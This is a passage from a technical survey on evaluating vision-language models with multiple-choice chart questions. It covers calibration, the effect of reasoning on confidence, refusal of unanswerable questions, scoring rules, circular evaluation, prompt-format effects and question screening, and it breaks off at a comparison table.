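
A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual score for this is the expected calibration error. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compute it by sorting a model's answers into ten bins by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

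Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. This invented example has 100 answers in three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 | 6 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 | 12.5 |

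The last column adds up to 18.5 percentage points, which papers usually write as 0.185.

This model could cut its calibration error to zero by stating 65% confidence on every question, since it is right 65% of the time overall. Its confidence would then not help identify the wrong answers. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

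Xuan and colleagues measured models' stated confidence on several kinds of image question, though not on charts alone. These results are for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question, and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. All the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro calibration error | MathVision accuracy (%) | MathVision calibration error |
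|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 56.0 | 0.111 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 51.0 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 43.0 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 40.8 | 0.580 |

If GPT-4.1 was overconfident at every level, an error of 0.535 at 43% accuracy means it stated about 97% confidence on average. Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's much better result to its being trained to reason with images. That may be right, but only two of their ten models had such training, and both came from OpenAI.

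They also gave models the same problem as a picture or as text, for example a function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. Most models were worse calibrated with the picture. GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's was 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text. o3 was better calibrated with pictures, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.081 for text.

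Option probabilities can be so uniformly high that no cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a probability of at least 0.9 to every one of its 2,000 answers about photographs. The probabilities averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right.

### Reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

Reasoning before answering tends to raise the probability a model gives its chosen option, even when that option is wrong. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multiple Choice Questions* with seven models on the text-only questions of MMLU. One prompt asked for the letter straight away, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. Every model gave its chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the rise was larger when the choice was wrong. Part of that difference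 may be a ceiling effect, because the models were already more confident in their right answers and had less room to rise.

Reasoning increased calibration error for five of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.11 to 0.28, while GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which can hide a rise in overconfidence. When Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that accuracy couldn't change, the error rose for all seven, including GPT-4o, whose error went from 0.07 to 0.09.

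Welch and colleagues found the same pattern in vision-language models. They scored each measure by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images:

| | Answers directly | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 63.6 | 70.4 | 80.3 |
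| Ranking by answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by the model's own yes/no check | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement over 10 runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The version trained to reason was the most accurate, but its answer probabilities were almost useless for telling which answers were right. Agreement became more useful with reasoning, but not in every case. On photographs of pets, where reasoning lowered accuracy, the ranking score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

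Welch and colleagues attribute the rise in probability to the text of the trace. Once the trace contains "the bar reaches 58", the answer 58 is easy to predict from the text, so its probability goes up whether or not the reading was right. To test this, they took 3,900 photograph questions whose traces mentioned the final answer and blanked out each mention. The ranking score for answer probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without any reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

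An elimination trace should have the same effect. Once a trace has rejected 41, 58 and 85, only 62 is consistent with the text, so the model should give it a probability near 100%, even if the reasons for rejecting the others were poor. This is a prediction, because neither study analyzed elimination traces separately.

A different problem with stated confidence is that it barely depends on the trace. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested small Qwen3-VL models, mostly on mathematical images. They replaced the part of a trace that describes the image with a different description and measured how much the model's confidence changed. It hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the standard model, and in 82% to 90% for a version that other researchers had trained to be well calibrated. Hiding the whole trace made both models more confident than hiding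 three quarters of it.

Expressions of doubt also had little effect on the models' confidence. About 23% of the standard model's traces contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Its confidence changed by no more than 0.02 after 79% of these phrases, and it did not generally fall. A larger version of the calibrated model had a calibration error of only 0.081, but it could achieve this by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking whether it had read the particular image correctly.

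### Agreement across redrawn charts

The best evidence on charts concerns agreement. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same data in eight styles, changing features such as colours, fonts and plotting software, and asked the same question about each version. The right answer is the same every time, so any disagreement comes from the model. They tested three open models on 1,050 questions about synthetic charts and compared agreement with the probability of the model's answer, using the AUROC:

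| Model | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, agreement | Accuracy, one chart (%) | Accuracy, majority of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.771 | 0.864 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.867 | 0.858 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.875 | 0.907 | 56.3 | 62.4 |

Agreement across redrawn versions of a chart was a better guide than answer probability for two models and tied with it for the third. It also worked better than agreement across eight answers about one image. In an earlier run, answer probability did better on every model because a software fault had drawn all the charts with one plotting library. The choice of library was later found to change answers more than any other style feature.

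Agreement misleads when the wrong answers concentrate on one value. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that if the most common wrong answer never makes up more than $1/L$ of all the wrong answers, then agreement above $1/L$, measured over enough runs, means that the majority is right. On questions where the majority was wrong, the median $L$ for the three models was between 1.33 and 1.50, so agreement would have to exceed roughly 67% to 75% to be trusted.

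Answer options can make this worse. On a free-response question, the June reader's small errors, such as 57 and 59, would show up as disagreement. With four options, nearly all of these answers become 58, which receives 95% of the wrong answers. The reader's agreement would then have to exceed 95% to guarantee a right answer.

Training a model to agree with itself doesn't help either. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers five times. On chart types left out of the training, the model agreed with itself more often each time, but the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points.

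### Chart questions with no answer

A model should refuse some questions no matter how well it reads the image. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counts a question as unanswerable when the evidence is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope, including when several answers are equally defensible.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, built a free-response test of this from scientific charts. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions, and people checked and corrected them. Of the 1,062 questions, 239 are ordinary and 823 have no valid answer, for one of three reasons. On the visitor chart they would look like this:

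- An irrelevant question asks about something the chart doesn't cover, such as the price of oil.
- A missing-information question fits the topic but needs data that isn't there, such as visitors in June of the year before.
- A contradictory question starts from a false claim, such as "June had more visitors than July. How many more?"

GPT-4o marked the answers. These are the scores for seven of the models, in per cent:

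| Model | Irrelevant | Missing information | Contradictory | Ordinary | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1 | 69.8 | 19.1 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.2 | 16.0 | 9.1 | 79.9 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 11.5 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 22.4 |
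| InternVL2.5-78B | 13.8 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 41.8 | 21.5 |

GPT-5 mini had the best score on ordinary questions but one of the worst on questions with no answer. Those make up more than three quarters of the test, so the overall score mostly measures how readily a model objects to a question. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort left its overall score at about 34%.

The strict marking affects these numbers. A model gets no credit if it gives the correct figures without pointing out that they contradict the false claim about June and July. It also fails if it answers an irrelevant question correctly from general knowledge, though many users would be content with that answer.

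Wang and colleagues also deliberately left out of the prompt any hint that refusing was allowed. They measured the hint's effect on the unanswerable questions in *CharXiv*. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 76.0% on them with the hint and 1.4% without it, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.6% and 18.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hint makes models refuse too often. That is plausible for the smaller model, but confirming it would require counting the answerable questions that each model refused.

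One way to include that count is dual accuracy, which *Dr. No* (2026) reports for multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed. A model earns the point only if it refuses the unsolvable version and answers the solvable one correctly. These questions are a harder version of the "none of the above" tests described earlier, because a model that always refuses scores zero.

*ChartQAPro* does give models the hint. People wrote its unanswerable questions to stay close to the chart's topic, for example asking for a day's total of hospital admissions that the chart doesn't show. These are accuracies in per cent:

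| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 57.6 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.1 | 29.0 |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 28.7 | 7.7 |
| ChartGemma | 8.4 | 0.3 |

Claude read charts best but ranked fourth at refusing unanswerable questions. InternVL2.5-8B did better on those but got fewer than a third of the other questions right, so it may refuse often whether or not a question can be answered. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

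### Scoring rules that put a price on guessing

Plain accuracy gives a model no reason to refuse or to admit doubt, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal. Teachers have used other scoring rules for decades, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six of them to language models. Four are useful for thinking about elimination. In the table, $k$ is the number of options and $d$ is the number of distractors that the model eliminates. The last three columns give the scores for a model that has rejected 41 and 85 on the June question and can't tell 58 from 62.

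| Rule | Score | Settles on 62 | Settles on 58 | Leaves both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 | not allowed |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, $-\frac{1}{k-1}$ if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Elimination | $\frac{d}{k-1}$, but 0 for striking out the key | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Elimination with a penalty | $\frac{d}{k-1}$, minus 1 for striking out the key | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
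| Confidence-based, low | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 | not allowed |
| Confidence-based, middle | 2 if right, −2 if wrong | 2 | −2 | not allowed |
| Confidence-based, high | 3 if right, −6 if wrong | 3 | −6 | not allowed |

Under negative marking that deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer, a blind guess among four options scores $\frac14 \times 1 - \frac34 \times \frac13 = 0$ on average. If a model has soundly eliminated all but 58 and 62, and the two are equally likely, guessing scores $\frac12 \times 1 - \frac12 \times \frac13 = 0.33$ on average, so the model should guess rather than abstain.

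Elimination scoring does reward leaving both options open, which earns 0.67 against an average of 0.5 for picking one at random. But it also gives random elimination a higher score than random guessing gets under plain accuracy. Striking out two of four options at random leaves the key in half the time and earns 0.67 when it does, for an average of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The version with a penalty lowers the 0.33 to zero.

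Under confidence-based marking, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$ at low confidence, $4p - 2$ at middle and $9p - 6$ at high. Middle confidence gives the highest expected score when $p$ is between two thirds and 80%, and high confidence does when $p$ is above 80%. The June reader, which is right 64% of the time, should declare low confidence.

### How 31 language models responded

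The test used 31 language models and 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. All the questions were text, so the results show how models respond to the rules on text questions, but not how they would respond on charts.

On ARC, negative marking and confidence-based marking hardly changed the order of the models. Their rank correlations with plain accuracy were 0.94 and 0.95, compared with 0.93 for a reworded version of the ordinary prompt. Both elimination rules changed the order more, with correlations of 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place under plain accuracy and came 18th under elimination. The top 20 models on ARC were within 2.5 points of each other on plain accuracy, so a small difference in score could mean a large change in rank.

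The scores themselves are more informative. These are percentages of the maximum:

| Model | MMLU, plain accuracy | MMLU, elimination | SuperGPQA, plain accuracy | SuperGPQA, elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.0 | 92.5 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 42.2 | 41.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 42.7 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 75.1 | 60.7 | 21.8 | 21.7 |

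A model can always match its plain accuracy under elimination scoring by striking out every option except the one it would have chosen. Yet 30 of the 31 models scored lower on MMLU under elimination, which fits the earlier finding that models do worse when prompted to pick out the wrong options. On SuperGPQA, 20 of the 31 scored higher. Its questions have many more options, so partial credit and luck both affect the score more. With ten options, striking out five at random scores 28% on average, while picking one at random scores 10%.

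Command R+ abstained most often on all three sets under negative marking, while OpenAI's models were among the least likely to abstain. On MMLU, a model with accuracy $A$ that never abstained would average $A - (1-A)/3$. That is 0.917 for GPT-5, which scored 0.920, and 0.668 for Command R+, which scored 0.618. Abstaining raises the expected score only on questions where the model would be right less than a quarter of the time, and Command R+ seems to have abstained on many it would have answered correctly.

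Llama models were the least likely to strike out options, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 came last on ARC and MMLU. *Check The Scoreboard* treats this as hesitation. Some of it may come from trouble with the required output format, since the same model scored 0 on ARC when the prompt asked it to spread probability over the options. Models may also have struck out fewer options than the penalised rule warranted, because the prompt set the penalty for striking out the correct answer at $k$ distractors, while the published scoring rule sets it at $k - 1$.

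Elimination scoring would suit chart questions better than most text questions, because it rewards partial knowledge, such as a rough reading of the chart. It would still give no credit to a model that reads the wrong bar and eliminates the correct answer, 62.

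## How to compare models and question formats

Accuracy on a multiple-choice chart benchmark depends on guessing, elimination and habits such as favouring one letter, as well as on chart reading. Testers can correct for some of these other factors by adjusting the score afterwards, but for others they have to ask the questions differently.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest adjustment rescales accuracy $A$ so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper still scores 1:

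$$A_c = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With four options, 70% accuracy gives a chance-corrected accuracy $A_c$ of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. If a model can answer some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, $A_c$ is the share it can answer. For a model that never abstains, $A_c$ also equals the average score under negative marking that deducts 1/3 point for each wrong answer.

The correction matters most when formats have different chance levels. On *ChartQAPro*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 78% on four-option questions and 65% on true/false questions. The corrected scores are 71% and 30%, which widens the gap from 13 points to 41. When every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change the order of the models.

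Subtracting the chance score also gives a better idea of how much a model gets from the text alone. Piercy and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about videos. It scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it. Measured above the 20% chance level, it kept 27.6 of 60.6 points without the video, or 45%, compared with 59% if chance is ignored. Even chance may be too low a baseline, because a simple rule that used only the wording of the questions and options, with no AI model, beat it by 3 to 10 points on their six benchmarks.

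The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses among all the options. A model that always rules out two options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, which the formula converts to 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers. The correction also doesn't make scores from different formats agree. The simulated June reader with a standard deviation of 5 scored 64% with one set of options, 95% with the widely spaced set and 46% in free response. Correcting the two multiple-choice scores gives 52% and 93%.

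### Adding more options

A longer list of options lowers the score expected from guessing. The best-known example for images is MMMU-Pro, a 2024 revision of the college-level benchmark MMMU. It drops questions that text-only models could answer and extends the lists to as many as ten options. In the calibration study described earlier, o3 reached 73.7% on MMMU-Pro, far above the 10% that guessing would earn on ten options. Because the revision changed both the questions and the lists, a model's lower score on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU doesn't measure the effect of the extra options alone.

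On a chart question, the effect of adding options depends on where they fall. If 5, 20, 100 and 120 are added to the June options of 41, 58, 62 and 85, the neighbours of 62 stay the same, so the June reader, which picks the option nearest its reading, still scores 64%. But the chance level falls to 12.5%, which raises its corrected score from 52% to 59% with no improvement in its reading. Adding only 65 to the original four options lowers the reader's score to 27%, because its reading must now fall between 60 and 63.5.

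### Circular evaluation

Circular evaluation guards against a model's preference for one letter, which adding options does not remove. The tester asks each question once for every rotation of its options and gives the point only if every answer is right, so a model that always answers "A" scores zero. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *MMBench*, along with a set of 3,217 questions about general images, each with two to four options. The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, so four rotations take less computation than four full runs.

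Suppose a model rules out 41 and 85 on the June question and makes a new random guess between 58 and 62 in each rotation. Its chance of passing all four is $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 2 when it answers once. If the model instead chooses 62 every time for a fixed reason, such as its closeness to the average of the options, it passes. Rotation changes the letters of the options but not their content, so it does not remove the effects of recall, a preference for long options or a consistent misreading.

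These are *MMBench* accuracies in per cent, measured with a single pass and with circular evaluation:

| Model | One pass | Every rotation right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |

InternLM-XComposer2 scores below the two commercial models when each question is asked once, but above them when a model must answer correctly under every rotation of the options. OpenFlamingo's score of 36.7% came almost entirely from answers that changed with the order of the options. GPT-4V was much more consistent. If its errors had been independent from one rotation to the next, it would have passed about 52% of the four-option questions and 72% of the two-option ones. It scored above both figures.

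Circular evaluation, which requires a correct answer in every rotation of the options, gets harder to pass as options are added. A model that is right 90% of the time in each rotation, independently, passes four rotations 66% of the time and ten rotations 35% of the time. For this reason, *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark on Japanese comics with up to seven options, adds a more lenient score that takes the most common answer over the rotations. Circular and single-pass scores aren't comparable, as *OnceSelect* (2026) warns, so a leaderboard that mixes them is misleading. The open-source toolkit *VLMEvalKit* (2024) can run any multiple-choice benchmark in circular mode.

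Strong recent models may not need every rotation of the options for every comparison. On tests of spatial reasoning, *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found broadly the same ranking with one pass as with all rotations, and concluded that one pass is enough. Shuffling the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by no more than 1.3 points on any of the six video benchmarks that Piercy and colleagues used. Neither result comes from charts, and the order of the options may have changed Claude Sonnet 4's score by up to 12 points in the small VLAT pilot described earlier. Running a sample of the questions in every rotation would show whether it is worth doing the same for the full set.

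### Brackets, dots and line breaks

Circular evaluation also doesn't control for how the prompt formats the options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* tested this with 48 prompts that had the same meaning, combining four kinds of label (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of punctuating the label ("A.", "A:", "A)" or "(A)") and three separators between options. Seven small open models answered five benchmarks in all 48 formats, with rotated options. The images were mostly photographs, and none of the five is a chart benchmark.

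The ranking of the models often changed with the format. On A-OKVQA, which asks common-sense questions about photographs, LLaVA-OV moved from second-last to first between two formats, a difference of nearly 50 points. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* traces much of this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Some tokenizers turn "(A" into a single piece, so "A" never appears in the prompt as a separate piece, although the model has to reply with that letter alone. In formats where this happened, LLaVA-1.5 lost an average of 43 points, LLaVA-OV 31 and Qwen2-VL 18, while Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 lost nothing.

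Some of the loss may come from how answers were graded rather than from which options the models chose. In its worst format, LLaVA-OV scored 3.8% on A-OKVQA, where guessing among valid labels would score about 25%. The grader accepted only an exact label, and the models could write no more tokens than a label needs, so a reply that began with a bracket would have been marked wrong. The paper checked how often models returned valid labels and concluded that invalid ones played a minor role, but this is hard to reconcile with a score so far below chance.

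A-OKVQA's standard format puts lowercase letters in double brackets. When the researchers replaced it with the format that had worked best for each model on a different benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 gained at least 60 points, LLaVA-OV 48 and Qwen2-VL 41. The same replacement changed scores on the other benchmarks by less than 4 points in either direction. Choosing a format this way therefore protects against one that works very badly for a model, but doesn't reliably improve scores otherwise.

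Larger models didn't consistently vary less across formats. On V*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored between 78.9% and 81.5% over the 48 formats. The 7-billion-parameter version scored between 72.7% and 81.7% and beat the larger one in 7 formats. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 varied by 5.9 points, more than the 4-billion-parameter version, which varied by 3.9. GPT-5.2-mini and GPT-5.2-nano each varied by about 4 points, and mini scored higher in every format. A gap of two or three points between two models in a single format is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even before accounting for sampling error. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both use the "(A)" style that hurt the older open models most.

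### Showing the options late

A tester can also withhold the options at first. The model sees only the chart and the question, reasons, and answers in its own words, then picks from the options in a second message. One run gives two scores, and the difference between them shows how much the options changed the results. For example, if a model answers 66 for June, which is outside the 5% tolerance, and then picks 62, it used the options to correct its answer.

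Piercy and colleagues did this with the video-searching agents described earlier. They saved each agent's messages and observations after every step, then restarted it from a saved point and revealed the options there. Revealing the options halfway changed which tools the agents used, with searches for clips rising from 4.0% to 10.1% of the next actions, but it didn't make them stop early or look at different parts of the video. Holding the options back until the last step barely changed the scores.

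This procedure keeps the options from influencing how a model reads the chart. The model can still eliminate options once it sees them, so the free answer remains the better measure of reading. In a related experiment, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* gave models their own free answers along with the options. Most models scored higher than in free response, but their scores still varied with the prompt format.

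### Marking free answers

Free-response versions of a test stop models from eliminating printed options, but the answers are harder to mark. Rule-based marking is easy to run and repeat, but it works badly on answers given in words. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* applied the official word-matching rule of VQAv2, a benchmark of short questions about photographs, to 12 models. GPT-4o scored 32% under the rule and 88% after people corrected the marking. The rule's ranking of the 12 models was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09) to the ranking from a GPT-4o judge that agreed closely with human markers.

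Judge models handle differences in wording better, but their scores depend on which judge is used. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about three months apart, marked the same long answers from 12 models on the MMVet benchmark. They ranked the models identically, but the later version gave scores 6% higher. Similarly, Piercy and colleagues found that repeated runs of one judge hardly differed, while switching judges changed accuracy by up to 11.9 points. A tester can therefore compare models marked by the same judge, but not scores from two papers that used different judges.

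Scoring programs that accept only a bare letter can distort multiple-choice results just as badly. One such program gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a score of 17.3% when the model answered a video benchmark's questions without seeing the video. A more tolerant program scored the same answers at 50.8%, because 562 of the 868 replies put the letter in brackets. *MMBench* uses GPT-4 to work out which option a badly formatted reply means, which added 23 points to the score of VisualGLM-6B, an early open model.

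### Harder distractors and the case for multiple choice

*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* argues for multiple choice by citing the marking problem. Zhang, Su and colleagues built AutoConverter, a system that uses several copies of GPT-4o to turn free-response questions into four-option ones. Some copies propose distractors, each specialising in one kind of mistake: a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, mishandled data or a biased reading of the question. Another criticises the proposals, and another selects the hardest. Two more check that only one option is correct and rewrite distractors that are too close to the correct answer, for up to three rounds.

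One example question is which species in a food web would suffer directly if all the rabbits died. The correct answer is the lion. AutoConverter's wrong options are the snake, for a reader who follows the wrong arrow, the deer, for one who confuses it with the rabbit in the picture, and the owl, which the loss of the rabbits doesn't affect directly. For a geometry question with the answer 8.5, it offers 17 for someone who gives the diameter instead of the radius.

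Four small models averaged 41.8% on MMMU questions with the original human-written distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a plain request to GPT-4o, and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. AutoConverter's distractors were therefore roughly as difficult as the human-written ones. Zhang, Su and colleagues then converted or revised questions from 20 benchmarks, including ChartQA and AI2D, to create VMCBench, which has 9,018 questions. Qwen2-VL-72B led with 85.0% overall and 90.1% on documents and charts, compared with 80.3% and 83.1% for GPT-4o.

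The benchmark still contains some errors. GPT-4o gave its top mark for correctness to 8,151 of the 9,450 converted questions. Human reviewers checked a sample of 1,101 of those and found 95% sound. They removed the faulty ones, but nobody checked the remaining 7,050 or so. If 5% of those are also faulty, about 350 bad questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. That matters little when comparing Qwen2-VL-72B with a model that scores 60%, but more when two models are two points apart.

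Distractors based on likely mistakes make elimination less effective, because a rough look no longer rules them out. The score is therefore a fairer measure of reading, but a model that misreads the chart or diagram may find its wrong answer among the options and so miss a clue that it made a mistake.

### The case for free response

The strongest evidence against relying on options is that removing them can change how models rank. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* also tested its seven models in free response on three of the benchmarks, with a judge model marking the answers. It compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The value was 0.67 on V*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (another set of high-resolution images) and 0.09 on A-OKVQA.

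On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL scored highest with options, at 86.8%, and lowest without them, at 30.3%. Five of the seven models scored between 30% and 35% in free response, and their order means little because, with 1,145 questions, chance alone moves each score by more than a point. Common-sense questions about photographs also tend to have several defensible answers, and the reference contains only one of them. The 0.52 and 0.67 are probably closer to what a chart benchmark would show, because most chart questions have a definite answer.

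Rankings appear more stable in text-only tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots the same 150 news questions with and without answer options. Scores were lower without options, but the differences between chatbots stayed about the same. On charts, however, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 swapped places between the two formats of *FinChart-Bench*, although the formats used different questions.

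Models are also less likely to decline an unanswerable question when they see answer options. In one category of unanswerable image questions in *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o declined 57% when it saw options and 89% when it didn't. This matters because people who ask about charts at work will sometimes ask for a number the chart doesn't show.

Ease of marking is also a weaker reason to use multiple choice for charts than for photographs. VQAv2 answers are words, and MMVet answers average 63 words. Most free-response chart answers are a number or a label, and a rule can mark a number once an expert has set the acceptable range. Free response is probably better for questions that ask for a value from the chart. Multiple choice still suits questions whose answer is a sentence, such as what a trend implies.

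A more radical alternative drops the question as well. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, had models describe 1,038 dense images, including charts and tables, and checked each description against about ten facts. The work comes from Johns Hopkins University and the company StepFun and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It is a new benchmark rather than an audit of existing ones. Some facts are essential, and others are details that models often get wrong. A judge model marks each one, and the score is

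$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

where $G$ is 1 if the description gets every essential fact right and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of error-prone details, and $r_i$ is 1 for each detail that is right. A description of the visitor chart that got every essential fact and three of six details right would score 0.5. One that misread June, if June's value were essential, would score 0 however good the rest was.

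ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored 70.1% and an early version of GPT-4o scored 12.6%. A model can't rely on eliminating options when it has to write a description, but it can leave out something it saw clearly. The reference descriptions are also biased. Three leading models wrote and revised them, and Wei and colleagues discarded every image on which the three failed to agree, which probably removed many of the hardest images.

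### Screening the questions

To find out which questions are faulty, a tester has to run each one with parts of it missing, because comparing whole formats doesn't show this. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, a general image benchmark. They showed the answer options in all four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither.

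Let $p_{vt}$, $p_v$, $p_t$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of a correct answer in those four conditions. The method computes four scores for each question:

| Type of question | Score |
|---|---|
| Needs image and question together | $p_{vt} - \max(p_v, p_t)$ |
| Image is enough | $p_v - \max(p_t, p_0)$ |
| Question is enough | $p_t - \max(p_v, p_0)$ |
| Either is enough | $\min(p_v, p_t) - p_0$ |

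Suppose models answer a food-web question correctly 90% of the time with the image, question and options, 85% without the image, 35% without the question and 30% from the options alone. The scores are 0.05, −0.50, 0.50 and 0.05, so the question and options are enough without the image, and the item tests biology instead of diagram reading. A sound chart question should score highest in the top row, because a reader needs the question to know which bar to read and the chart to see its height.

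The full method estimates the probabilities from a statistical model of each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, not from raw accuracies. It combines them with a separate estimate of how much information the image and text contain about the answer. As a check, people answered 1,000 questions from each benchmark with the image or the question missing. The method's category matched the human one 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random labels, 42% for raw accuracy gaps and 56% for the best earlier method.

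Part of the disagreement may come from the human labels. A condition counted as enough if at least three of five people answered correctly. If all five guessed, that would happen about 10% of the time with four options and half the time with two. One of the paper's food-web examples has only two options. The profiles also depend on the models used. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues note that models that struggle with a kind of table can make its visual evidence look less important than it is.

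The four categories don't cover questions that models can answer from the options alone. Models do equally well on such questions in all four conditions, so every score in the table is zero. Anyone using the method on charts should therefore look at $p_0$ separately. The method's error rate is roughly two in five, so it can pick out questions for a person to inspect but shouldn't be used to delete them automatically.

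Screening questions with other models can also miss a fault specific to the model being tested. *MMBench* removed questions after checking them with leading text-only models. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), SlideChat, a model trained to read microscope slides of tissue, scored 74.8% on multiple-choice questions with the slide and 74.4% without it. The general language model inside it scored only 43.5% without the slide, close to the 40.7% baseline based on answer letters. About 31 points came from patterns that SlideChat had learned in training, which testing a general model wouldn't reveal. Giving SlideChat the wrong slide produced the same result as removing the slide. The Polish benchmark *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) likewise runs the models it evaluates without the image, and separately without the question.

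### Comparing two models on the same questions

Once the questions are fixed, a tester still has to decide whether a gap between two models is more than luck. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 |

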